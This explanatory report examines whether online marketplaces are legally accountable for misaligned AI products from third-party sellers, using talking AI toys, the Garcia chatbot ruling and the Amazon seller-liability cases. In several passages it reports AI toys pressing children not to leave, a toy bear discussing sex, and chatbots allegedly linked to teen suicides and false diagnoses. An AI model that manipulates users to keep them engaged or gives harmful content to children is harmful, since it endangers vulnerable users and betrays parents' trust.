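# Should online marketplaces be accountable for misaligned AI products sold by third parties?

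## How AI products reach buyers through online marketplaces

Online marketplaces, such as Amazon, eBay and app stores, let other businesses, known as third-party sellers, sell goods or software to consumers. The sellers supply the products and set the prices, and the marketplace operator charges them fees. A growing number of these products are AI-enabled, meaning that their behaviour towards the user comes from a machine-learning model, often one that runs on a remote server. Talking toys are the best-documented kind.

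When an AI product sold on a marketplace behaves badly, its maker may be abroad, its seller may have disappeared, and the company that trained the model may never have heard of the product. The marketplace is usually easy to find and able to pay. Whether it should be accountable for the product is a question for liability law, safety regulators and the marketplaces' own rules. The question became more urgent in December 2026. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported that Amazon had taken down a number of children's AI toys, and *Breaking News* (Verghese, 2026) reported that eBay had followed.

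### The scale of third-party selling

Third-party sellers accounted for 61% of the units sold on Amazon worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, excluding its Whole Foods grocery chain (Amazon, 2026). That share has changed little recently. It fell from a peak of 62% at the end of 2024 to 60% in early 2026, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Is Regaining 1P Unit Share*, apparently mainly because of Amazon's growing grocery sales.

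Sellers paid Amazon $46.8 billion in that quarter, and about $172 billion in 2025, for services such as commissions, fulfilment and shipping. Shoppers paid a good deal more than that for the goods. Many of the sellers are far from their customers. Amazon told investors in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US law requires of listed companies, that China-based sellers account for "significant portions" of its income from seller services and advertising.

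Figures for AI toys are much rougher. U.S. Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand (2026) wrote in March that a quick search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned over 2,000 results, priced from under $10 to $999, but they did not say how many were toys with a chatbot inside. In the autumn, a coalition led by the children's advocacy group Fairplay found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site and nearly 30 on its UK site, most of them from little-known third-party vendors, according to *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026). The coalition's count is the better guide to how many such toys were on offer, though neither figure measures sales.

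### A plush fox, from factory to child

In an invented example, a company in Shenzhen, the product maker, designs a plush fox with a microphone, a speaker and a Bluetooth chip. It has no AI model of its own, so it pays for access to one that a model developer in California trained and runs. A two-person trading firm in Hong Kong, the third-party seller, buys 3,000 foxes and offers them on a large marketplace for $39 each. A mother in Ohio orders one for her four-year-old son, installs the product maker's app on her phone and pairs the fox with it.

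Almost everything that determines the fox's answer happens outside the fox. When the boy asks a question, the microphone picks it up and the app forwards the recording to the product maker's server. Software there turns the speech into text, adds a standing set of instructions (be a cheerful fox, use short sentences, avoid frightening subjects) and the last few exchanges for context, and sends it all to the model developer's computers. The model returns a sentence or two. The product maker may filter the reply before other software converts it to a voice and the fox's speaker plays it.

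The product maker has the most control. It chose the model, wrote the instructions and set the filter, and it can change any of them at any time. If it keeps logs, it also knows what its toy foxes have been saying to children. It knows much less about how the developer trained the model or how the next version will respond to the same instructions.

The model developer controls the model and can close the product maker's account. OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the Singapore company behind a talking bear called Kumma, in November 2025 after the consumer group U.S. PIRG reported on the bear's conversations, as Michigan Public's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* recounts. It is less clear what a developer knows about a toy's users. The fox's requests reach it as text from a paying customer, and that text may not reveal that the user is four years old. Public Citizen's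 *AI is not a Toy* notes that most of the models in these toys are closed to users under 13, yet toy companies pay for them and build them in. Even after a developer closes an account, it can be unclear which model a toy uses. FoloToy kept advertising access to an OpenAI model while OpenAI maintained that the ban stood, and Futurism could not establish which model the toys were using.

The Hong Kong seller may never have taken a fox out of its box, but it controls the listing's title, photographs, price and age label. Real sellers have been careless with these details at best. Many of the listings that the Fairplay coalition found had "for kids 3+" in the title but an age setting of 16 to 18.

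No one at the marketplace has talked to the fox either, and the marketplace has no access to the product maker's server. Unlike the other companies, it has the seller's account details, sales records, complaints and reviews, and a way to contact every buyer. It decides whether the listing appears and how prominently, takes the payment, and can remove the offer within minutes.

That leaves the mother, who sees the listing and whatever the app shows her, while her son only hears the voice. Some makers let parents see the conversations. Curio, which makes a talking toy called Gabbo, encourages parents to monitor the chats through its app.

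### Three routes to the buyer

The same fox can reach Ohio in three ways, and a good deal of the law turns on which one it took.

In a listing-only sale, the Hong Kong firm keeps the toy foxes in its own storeroom. The marketplace displays the offer, collects the mother's payment and passes it to the firm, minus a commission. The firm posts the toy itself, so the marketplace never handles it.

In a fulfilled sale, the seller sends its products in bulk to the marketplace's warehouse, and the marketplace stores, packs and ships them as orders come in. Angela Bolger bought a laptop battery in 2015 through Amazon's version of this service, Fulfilled by Amazon. According to Koh's *Amazon Can Be Held Liable for Defective Third Party Products*, Amazon warehoused the battery, processed the payment and shipped the item in Amazon-branded packaging. After the battery exploded and burned her, Bolger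 could not locate the seller, a Hong Kong company called Lenoge Technology.

In the marketplace's own retail sale, the marketplace buys the foxes first and resells them, as any shop would.

| | Listing-only sale | Fulfilled sale | Marketplace's own retail sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the fox when the mother orders | Hong Kong firm | Hong Kong firm | Marketplace |
| Who stores and ships it | Hong Kong firm | Marketplace | Marketplace |
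| Seller on the paperwork | Hong Kong firm | Hong Kong firm | Marketplace |
| What the marketplace earns | Commission | Commission, storage and delivery fees | The retail margin |

A shopper may hardly notice the difference, since all three kinds of offer can appear together in the same search results. Amazon, however, reports its retail sales separately from its services to sellers. Of those services, it states, "We are not the seller of record in these transactions." This statement covers both the sales Amazon fulfills and those it only lists. It describes how Amazon classifies the transactions and does not bind a court.

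The difference between listing-only and fulfilled sales means little for apps, because there is no parcel to ship. Suppose the product maker also sells the fox's character as a phone app, without the plush toy. The app store's operator decides whether to admit the app, stores it, delivers a copy to each phone and commonly handles the payment, but the model that produces the conversation stays on the developer's computers. App stores also matter to the plush version, because the fox cannot talk without its phone app. If the store removed that app, new owners' foxes would be silent, but phones that already had the app would normally keep it.

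### What separates the fox from a kettle

An inspector can learn a lot about a batch of kettles by boiling one of them a few times. The fox is harder to inspect, partly because it can give different answers to the same question. A language model builds its reply in small pieces. At each step, it uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, and most products then pick one with some randomness. Suppose one reply in a thousand is harmful. A tester who asks a hundred questions has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful replies (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). If all 3,000 foxes sell and each answers twenty questions a day, children will hear about sixty harmful replies a day.

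The fox can also change after the sale. The product maker can rewrite its instructions or switch to a cheaper model overnight, and the toy will behave differently with no visible sign of the change. Updates can also fix problems. FoloToy altered Kumma after PIRG's tests and an internal safety audit, according to The National (2025). When such a fix is made on the server, it can reach toys already in people's homes, whereas a kettle maker cannot repair a faulty thermostat remotely. But because a test only shows how a toy behaved on the day of the test, a marketplace that approved the fox in September cannot be sure it will behave the same way in December.

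No one can see the fault by looking at the product, either. A photograph or physical inspection can reveal a frayed cable, but not bad instructions stored on a server in another country. The packaging seldom helps. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* states that AI toy makers do not adequately disclose which models they use, how they tested the product or what guardrails they put in place.

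### Misaligned, misused or broken

A misaligned product is an AI-enabled product that behaves in ways its maker did not intend or its users could not reasonably expect, and that may harm those users. For example, a toy fox is misaligned if a child asks it about dragons and it explains how to light a match. The definition includes users' expectations because makers may intend some unwelcome behaviour. PIRG's testers found that two toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving when they said they had to go (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A maker might want this because it keeps children playing, but the behaviour still counts as misaligned because a parent would not expect it from a soft toy.

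Misuse is different from misalignment. If a teenage cousin spends an evening prompting the toy fox until it swears, the cousin has worked to defeat the product's limits, and we learn little from the result about what a four-year-old would hear. The boundary is not always clear. Researchers prompted the Kumma bear before it talked at length about sex, and a toymaker could call that misuse. But small children ask leading questions all day without meaning anything by them, so a toy for them has to cope with a fair amount of prompting. The problem also extends well beyond Kumma. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews children's media and technology, judged 27% of the outputs in its AI toy tests inappropriate for children.

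Physical faults are the familiar kind, and product law developed around them. If the fox's battery overheats, the fox is dangerous in the same way as Bolger's laptop battery, and the model is not the cause. One toy can have both a physical fault and a problem with its model.

### Three kinds of accountability

A marketplace can be accountable for the fox in one sense and free of responsibility in another.

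The marketplace may have to pay compensation. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless, but the injured person has to prove the defect and the harm it caused. Negligence also requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. For instance, the boy's family might argue that the marketplace left the fox listed after forty complaints. It is still disputed how far either rule applies to a company that only hosted or handled the sale, and Amazon describes the law on the liability of online service providers as "currently unsettled".

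A marketplace may also owe duties to a regulator, and these can apply before anyone is hurt. The main duty here concerns recalls, which are formal actions to warn buyers of a dangerous product and to repair, replace or refund it. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees toy recalls. Three senators have urged its acting chairman to address and regulate the safety risks of AI in toys, according to the U.S. Senate's *Klobuchar, Cantwell, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*.

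Marketplaces also set their own rules. Amazon, for example, requires brands to get approval before they sell AI-enabled toys. Under its A-to-z Guarantee, it may also reimburse customers, up to certain limits, when goods never arrive or differ materially from the description. A marketplace can adopt or drop such rules faster than any legislature could act.

The usual penalty under these private rules is delisting, which removes an offer from the marketplace. This stops further sales there but does not affect units already sold. If the Hong Kong firm has sold 2,000 of its foxes when the listing comes down, those toys stay in children's bedrooms, still connected to the product maker's server and answering questions. For that reason, the Fairplay coalition asked Amazon and eBay to warn customers who had already bought AI toys and to offer refunds, as well as to suspend listings.

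## When an AI product's behaviour counts as a defect

A family seeking compensation from a marketplace under strict liability has to show that there was a product and that it was defective. Both points are open to dispute when the harm comes from an AI's words. Suppose the boy in Ohio follows his toy fox's advice on lighting a match and burns his hand. If the fox's battery had burned him, the family's lawyer could rely on decades of cases. Far fewer cases deal with what a language model says, and most of those concern chatbots on phones and computers.

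### Products, services and speech

American product liability is mostly state law, but state courts often borrow from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. Software does not fit this definition easily, and courts long treated it as a service (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The European Union avoids this problem by including software in its own definition.

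Lawyers for the maker of a plush fox would argue that the toy is a product but its conversation is not, and they could cite precedent. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim from two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the physical book was a product but the ideas in it were not. It also suggested that software might be different if it failed to produce the result its designers intended. The fox's advice about matches seems similar to a bad entry in a mushroom guide, although no author wrote it.

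Whether the conversation counts as a product or a service matters a great deal for a marketplace. Strict liability can apply to a seller that did not make a defective product, because the seller passed it along. If the conversation is a service, the family can still sue the company that provided it for negligence, but the marketplace did not provide it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character A.I., an app for chatting with AI characters. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. The defendants asked Judge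 Anne Conway to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

Judge Conway let the product claims about the app's design proceed, but excluded claims about the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that mimicked human mannerisms. The judge wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

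That reasoning favours plaintiffs, because a lawyer can describe almost any harmful reply as the result of a missing filter. The mushroom readers could similarly have blamed their publisher for not hiring a fact-checker. Using this reasoning, the family in Ohio would argue that the fox had no limit on dangerous subjects and no setting for a child's age, and put less emphasis on the wording of the match advice.

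The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech that users had a right to receive. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the defendants had not explained why a language model's words are expressive. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, takes the opposite view and points out that First Amendment protection would probably defeat most negligence claims too. A company that sells talking AI toys could try the same defence by asserting children's right to hear what the toys say.

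Google stayed in the case as an alleged component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective. The fox's model developer might not be liable under the second rule if it sold the toy company the same access it sells to everyone. Character A.I. was available in Apple's and Google's app stores, where it was rated 12+ until August 2024, but the ruling does not address what an app store owes its users.

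Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed outright. The judge refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025, and in January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle several suits, including Garcia's, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. *Garcia* is therefore a preliminary decision by one trial judge. No appeals court has reviewed it, and it does not bind courts in Ohio.

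### Rulings and a bill since Garcia

Lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco may provide the next important answer on when an AI product's behaviour counts as a defect. The families argue that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are product defects, while OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. In February 2026, the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) ordered that a group of the suits be coordinated. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counted twelve suits in the group, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 by December.

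Other decisions in 2026 have gone against technology companies without settling the point. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts how a California jury in March found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but a negligence claim does not require a product. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google lost its bid in July to end a defamation suit over false statements by its AI. That case suggests that a company may have to answer for its AI's output even if the output is speech. However, defamation law protects reputations and would not cover a physical injury such as a boy's burned hand.

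Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat them as products. Individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue within four years, even over harm that predates the law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

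Developers would be the main defendants under the AI LEAD Act. According to PolicySoup, an unofficial bill tracker, they would be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers, the businesses that put a system to use, would be liable when they substantially modify or intentionally misuse it. A marketplace that only lists or ships a toy does neither, so the bill would probably add little to a claim against it. PolicySoup lists the bill as in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

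### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

If a court accepts that the fox's behaviour is part of a product, the family still has to show a defect. The Restatement lists three kinds.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's own design. Suppose a technician's mistake leaves 200 of the 3,000 foxes connected to a test server that has no child-safety instructions. Those 200 have a manufacturing defect, however careful the company was. This is the easiest kind of defect to prove, but most bad AI behaviour comes from units that match their maker's design.

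A design defect is present in every unit. If the company never restricted dangerous subjects, all 3,000 foxes have the same weakness, including those that have never discussed matches.

A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks. The boy cannot read, so any warning has to reach his mother, and she would see one on the box only after paying. Under Florida law, as *Garcia* describes it, a warning claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the label or already knew the risk. At that stage, Megan Garcia only had to allege that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers, not show a history of heeding warnings. A warning also does not excuse a bad design if the maker could reasonably have removed the danger.

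### Two tests for a design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the parents in Raine v. OpenAI, one of the San Francisco cases, rely on this idea. The fox would very likely fail the test, because no ordinary parent expects a soft toy to teach a four-year-old to strike a match. A listing title that includes "for kids 3+" helps create the expectation of safety.

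The consumer expectations test works less well for complicated technology. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), California's Supreme Court limited it to cases in which people know from everyday experience what safety to expect. Jurors who are familiar with soft toys may have no idea how often a good language model makes a mistake.

The other test compares risks and benefits. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Ohio's statute generally requires proof that a practical and technically feasible alternative existed when the product left the manufacturer.

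Some invented figures show how the comparison works. At sixty harmful replies a day, the 3,000 foxes produce about 22,000 a year. If one in 10,000 of those leads to a burn, and each burn costs $50,000 in treatment and suffering, the yearly harm is about $110,000. A second filter that costs $2 per fox and stops 98% of the harmful replies would prevent about $107,000 of that harm for $6,000. A real jury would have much rougher numbers and would also consider how many harmless answers the filter blocked.

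The family could propose several other designs:

- **A narrower model** would handle only stories, animals and songs, and would refuse everything else. It lowers the risk without removing it, because a story about a dragon can still lead to fire.
- **Scripted answers** would let the fox choose among, say, 2,000 replies that people had written and checked. The fox could not invent advice about matches, but it could no longer hold an open conversation.
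- **A chat switch** would let a parent turn off the conversation and keep the songs. It costs almost nothing, but if chat is on by default it protects only families who already know about the danger.

The toy company would object that a scripted fox is a different product. The Restatement's commentary discusses a similar dispute about a toy gun that fires hard pellets. A gun that shoots water or ping-pong balls is a reasonable alternative if the category is toy guns in general, but there is no alternative if buyers value realism so much that only hard-pellet guns are comparable. Open conversation is the fox's main selling point, so its maker would argue for the narrow category. The broader one seems more sensible for a toy aimed at four-year-olds, since children enjoyed talking dolls with recorded phrases long before language models existed.

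### Where AI behaviour strains the tests

Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google argued in May 2026 that chatbots' "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability. But a product that fails only occasionally can still be defective, as brakes that fail once in a thousand stops are. The fox's bad reply is better assessed as a possible design defect than as a manufacturing defect, such as one cracked bottle in a batch. Every fox runs the same model with the same settings, and a fox that gives a bad answer is the same product when it gives a good one. The error rate is therefore part of the design, and the useful question is whether another design would have lowered it.

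Some faults appear only after hours of conversation. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), lawyers for a 13-year-old allege that Google's Gemini chatbot diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders when she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. If a maker can foresee long use, passing a five-minute test is a poor defence. An alternative design could end each session after twenty minutes or start the conversation afresh.

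The Restatement judges a product as it was at the time of sale. If the fox was safe in September and the toy company switched to a cheaper model in November, the Hong Kong seller and the marketplace can argue that the toy was safe when they passed it on. The family could reply that the fox was defective from the start because the toy company could change it without testing the change. That argument is stronger against the toy company, which kept control of the fox, than against anyone who only sold or shipped it. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit over a similar change, in which the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old ChatGPT user, blames his death on ChatGPT's behaviour after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

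**Strange prompts.** A maker has to allow for foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, and K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) identifies such misuse as one way parties frame AI cases. A four-year-old asking about fire ten times in a row is foreseeable, but an adult trying to defeat the filter is much less so. The family could not rely on that adult's transcript alone to show a defect.

**Psychological harm.** Suppose the fox tells the boy that monsters come for children who sleep, and he has nightmares for months. Courts have traditionally been cautious about emotional harm without physical injury. Ohio's product liability statute counts "serious emotional distress" as harm, so his family would not need to show physical injury, but ordinary upset would not be enough. They would also have to show that the fox caused the nightmares, rather than, say, a new school or a frightening film.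 Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), which advises defendants, lists injury, causation and the need for a feasible alternative design among the limits on AI claims.

### Who can prove what

The family's evidence is the toy fox, the burn and a four-year-old's account of what the toy said to him. Companies hold most of the other evidence.

| Evidence | Who is likely to hold it | What it could show |
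|---|---|---|
| Recording or transcript of the conversation | Product maker, sometimes the parent's app | What the fox said, and what led up to it |
| Instructions and filter settings on that day | Product maker | Whether the fox followed its own design |
| Model version and safety tests | Model developer | Known weaknesses and possible alternatives |
| Complaints, reviews and listing history | Marketplace | What buyers expected and who knew of earlier incidents |

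Buying another fox and asking it the same question may prove little, because the answer varies and the company may have changed the model since the accident. The transcript is therefore crucial. Even families with more evidence can struggle to get information. Charbel Habib, whose son's death is the subject of one of the San Francisco suits, told reporters that his family received no information for three months after Lebanese investigators began examining the boy's devices, according to Focal News.

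American courts can order the parties to hand over logs, instructions and test results before trial, and can penalise a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit. They can do less about records that a toy company routinely deleted before then. If the server is in Shenzhen, Chinese law bars the company from giving the data to a foreign court without official approval. The model developer in California is easier to reach, but its records may not show which toy a request came from.

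Some rules help plaintiffs who lack technical evidence. Since Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), if a plaintiff in California shows that a product's design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Restatement also lets a jury infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, without proof of the specific fault. Under either rule, the plaintiff must still show what the AI product did, such as giving harmful advice.

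The marketplace's complaint records could fill part of that gap if other parents had reported the same toy talking about matches. Courts usually admit earlier incidents as evidence of a defect only when they are substantially similar to the one in dispute. Similarity is easier to show for forty overheated batteries than for forty conversations in which the toy used different words each time.

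## When American courts treat a marketplace as the seller

Suppose the family in Ohio obtains a transcript and can prove that the fox was defective. The toy company in Shenzhen ignores the lawsuit, and the Hong Kong trading firm has closed. Under strict liability, the marketplace owes the family compensation only if it legally counts as a seller of the fox. American courts have been debating this question for years, nearly always with Amazon as the defendant. The leading cases involved ordinary products such as batteries and hoverboards, none of which contained a language model.

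### Why shops answer for products they did not make

A toy shop can be strictly liable for a burn from a faulty toy even if nobody there could have spotted the fault. California's Supreme Court imposed strict liability on manufacturers in Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963). A year later, in Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co., it extended the rule to a dealer who had sold a new Ford with allegedly faulty brakes. The court reasoned that a retailer is sometimes the only business in the chain that an injured customer can reach, that it may be able to press the manufacturer to make safer goods, and that it can share the cost with its suppliers, for instance by making them promise to reimburse it.

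Courts do not impose this liability on everyone who helps make a sale. California courts have exempted auctioneers of used machinery and finance companies that buy equipment only to lease it out. Neither has a lasting relationship with the maker, so neither can do much about safety. Texas exempts auctioneers, advertising agencies, newspapers and shipping companies. Amazon has repeatedly argued that it should be exempt too, because it provides services and third parties do the selling.

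### The cases Amazon lost

In *Heather Oberdorf v. Amazon.com* (2019), the ring on a dog collar broke during a walk, and the leash recoiled and permanently blinded the dog's owner in one eye. A vendor called The Furry Gang had listed the collar on Amazon and shipped it directly, and nobody could find the vendor afterwards. The Third Circuit held, by two votes to one, that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law because it did much more in the sale than publish a listing. The majority replied to the dissenting judge that a company does not escape strict liability by choosing a business model that "fails to prioritize consumer safety", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

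Lawyers still cite *Oberdorf*, and other judges may find its argument persuasive, but it has no binding force. The full Third Circuit vacated the ruling in August 2019 when it agreed to rehear the case. In June 2020 it asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court to decide the point, according to Duane Morris' *Third Circuit Seeks Help Deciphering Pennsylvania Strict Liability Law* (2020). The parties settled before that court answered, according to Steptoe's *Recent Losing Streak for Online Marketplaces Signals Developing Liability Trend*.

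California courts accepted that kind of argument, and their rulings stand. The California Court of Appeal's *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020) concerned a laptop battery that exploded after Angela Bolger bought it in a sale fulfilled by Amazon. Amazon took $4.87 of the $12.30 price. Bolger dealt only with Amazon and believed it had sold her the battery. The court held that Amazon was a direct link in the chain of distribution, whatever its label, and then applied the reasons from *Vandermark*. Two of the companies Bolger sued never appeared, and serving papers on a third, in China, would have taken two or three years. Amazon could pressure sellers, and it had begun to require safety certification from new sellers of replacement batteries. Its contracts already required sellers to reimburse it for claims.

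The California Court of Appeal's *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC* (2021) went further, because the seller's side shipped the product and Amazon never touched it. Kisha Loomis bought her son a $370 hoverboard that caught fire while charging, and she burned a hand and a foot fighting the flames. Amazon compared itself to a shopping mall. The court replied that mall owners do not usually pass on each customer's payment and messages, or charge a fee on every item. It saw Amazon's role as similar to a retailer's, because Amazon had dealt with the customer, taken the order, sent it to the seller, collected the money and kept 15%.

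Under the *Loomis* court's alternative test, a company outside the ordinary chain of distribution can be strictly liable if it profits directly from the sale, its role is necessary to bring the product to consumers, and it can substantially influence how the product is made or distributed. Amazon's power to demand certification was enough to send the question of its influence to trial.

Delisting a product or blocking its seller did not protect Amazon from these claims. Amazon had removed every third-party hoverboard six days before Loomis's arrived, and it had blocked the battery's seller before Bolger's battery exploded. Both rulings are limited, because they come from an intermediate court and let the buyers go to trial without finding that either product was defective. California's Supreme Court declined to review *Bolger*.

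The Supreme Court of Louisiana took a different approach in *Pickard v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2024). Archie Pickard died after a battery charger allegedly set fire to his home. Jisell, a Chinese company, owned the charger, and Amazon stored and shipped it. State law defines a seller as someone in the business of conveying "title to or possession of" a product. Amazon argued for the property-law meaning of possession, which requires an intention to own. The court held, 4–3 by Louisiana Law Blog's count, that physical custody and control were enough.

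That did not make Amazon liable, because Louisiana's product liability statute applies only to manufacturers. A seller counts as a manufacturer if it influenced the feature of the product's design, construction or quality that caused the damage, or if it is the "alter ego" of a foreign manufacturer. Judges decide whether a seller is an alter ego by looking at shared ownership, who handles the warranty, who prepares the product for distribution, and any other relevant evidence. The federal trial court then gave the alter-ego rule a reading that a law review note, *Piercing Amazon's Corporate Veil*, describes as novel. As a result, Amazon remains exposed to liability, according to White and Williams' *Amazon Can Still Be Liable in Louisiana*.

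### The cases Amazon won

The Supreme Court of Texas gave the fullest defence of Amazon's position in *Amazon.com, Incorporated v. Morgan McMillan* (2021). A 19-month-old girl opened a television remote and swallowed its button battery, which permanently damaged her esophagus. The remote came from an Amazon warehouse but belonged to a seller with an address in China, who never responded to the lawsuit. Five justices held that in an ordinary sale, a company can be a product's seller only if it gave up title to the product somewhere along the chain of distribution. Amazon never held title, so it was not the seller. Goldman's *Texas Supreme Court Says Amazon Isn't the Seller of Marketplace Items* recounts that the two dissenting justices stressed Amazon's control over the entire process. Four days later, the Fifth Circuit's *McMillan v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2021) applied the Texas court's answer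 and reversed the trial court.

The Fourth Circuit had relied on the same ground in Erie Insurance v. Amazon (2019). The insurer had paid for a Maryland house fire that began with a headlamp, and it sued Amazon to recover the money.

Two other courts ruled for Amazon because it had too little control over the product. In Fox v. Amazon (2019), the Sixth Circuit applied Tennessee law to a hoverboard that burned down a family's home. Stiner v. Amazon (2020), decided by the Ohio Supreme Court, concerned Logan Stiner, an 18-year-old who died after taking caffeine powder that a friend had bought on the site. Ohio's statute makes "suppliers" liable, including anyone who "otherwise participates in the placing of a product in the stream of commerce". The court read those words as requiring some control over the product, which Amazon lacked because the seller had stored and shipped the powder.

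In all eight cases, the third-party seller owned the goods until the customer bought them.

| Case | Product and harm | Who shipped it | Was Amazon a seller or supplier? | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Oberdorf* (Pennsylvania law) | Dog collar, blindness in one eye | Seller | Yes, but the ruling was later vacated | Large role in the sale |
| *Bolger* (California) | Laptop battery, burns | Amazon | Yes | Link in the chain, policy |
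| *Loomis* (California) | Hoverboard, burns | Seller's side | Yes | Link in the chain, policy |
| *Pickard* (Louisiana) | Battery charger, fatal fire | Amazon | Yes, but liability needs more | Physical custody and control |
| *Erie* (Maryland law) | Headlamp, house fire | Amazon | No | No title |
| *Fox* (Tennessee law) | Hoverboard, house fire | Seller | No | Too little control |
| *Stiner* (Ohio) | Caffeine powder, death | Seller | No | Too little control |
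| *McMillan* (Texas) | Remote control, injured esophagus | Amazon | No | No title |

The main difference between these cases was which state's law applied. The delivery route does not explain the results, since Amazon won two of the four cases in which it fulfilled the sale and two of the four in which it only listed the product. In *Oberdorf*, *Erie* and *Fox*, federal judges were predicting how a state's own courts would rule, so the rulings from the top courts of Texas, Ohio and Louisiana carry more weight.

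### Title, control or policy

The title test is attractive because it is predictable. A company knows on the day of the sale whether it ever owned the goods, and the answer will be the same for later sales. The Supreme Court of Texas pointed out that if "delivering" a product were enough, every mail carrier might be a seller. But the marketplace drafts the contract under which it never takes title, and the buyer sees only a small "sold by" line. The Texas justices wrote that Amazon had developed "a business model that is not title dependent". Under the title test, a company can do nearly everything a shop does and avoid a shop's liability. That result is hard to reconcile with the reasons for holding shops liable, although the test may still be the correct reading of a particular state's statute.

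Supporters of a control test can argue that a company with the goods in its hands can refuse them, open a box, or destroy the stock. The Supreme Court of Louisiana answered the worry about mail carriers by reasoning that the Postal Service does not collect the purchase price for the seller and would in any case be liable only if it acted as a manufacturer. The test's weakness is that a company can hold a sealed box and know little about what is inside. Justice Hughes, dissenting in *Pickard*, objected that controlling a transaction and its delivery is not the same as controlling a product's design or quality.

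Courts also disagree about how much control is enough. In 2020, the Ninth Circuit applied an Arizona test that weighs several factors. Doberneck's *Is Amazon a Seller?* explains that Amazon was not a seller under that test, even though it had stored, boxed and mailed the product. Amazon had never taken title, its fee was a small benefit, and the third party's name was on the website and the receipt.

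California's judges care more about what liability would achieve. Justice Wiley put this view most plainly in a separate opinion in *Loomis*, arguing that courts should put the cost of accidents on companies that can prevent them cheaply, and that Amazon can stop sales and warn past buyers. In the invented fox example, harm of about $110,000 a year across 3,000 foxes comes to about $37 per fox, while a 15% commission on the $39 toy is $5.85. A marketplace that had to pay for the burns would drop the fox or require the $2 filter, which would cut the expected harm to about 73 cents per fox.

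Amazon told the California Court of Appeal that it can act only after a product has proved unsafe, and that shoppers and small businesses would pay for its liability. The court answered that Amazon already asks for safety documents before it lists some goods. The court also thought that spreading a loss among those who profited from the sale was fairer than leaving it with one injured person. Amazon's better argument may be that legislatures should decide whether to extend liability. The California judges replied that courts created strict liability and can extend it. That reply is weaker in Texas, Ohio and Louisiana, where the legislature has written its own definition of a seller or supplier.

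### Innocent sellers

Many states have softened the old rule for shops with "innocent seller" statutes, which protect a business that only passed along a defective product. The protection varies by state, as Law360's *Retailers Must Navigate State Innocent-Seller Law Patchwork* notes. In Texas, a seller that did not manufacture the product is not liable unless the injured person proves an exception. The exceptions include cases where the seller helped design the product, altered it, controlled its warnings or knew about the defect, and cases where the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. Similarly, a supplier in Ohio is normally liable only for its own negligence or misstatements, but it is liable as if it were the manufacturer when the claimant cannot sue the manufacturer in Ohio or cannot collect from it because it is insolvent.

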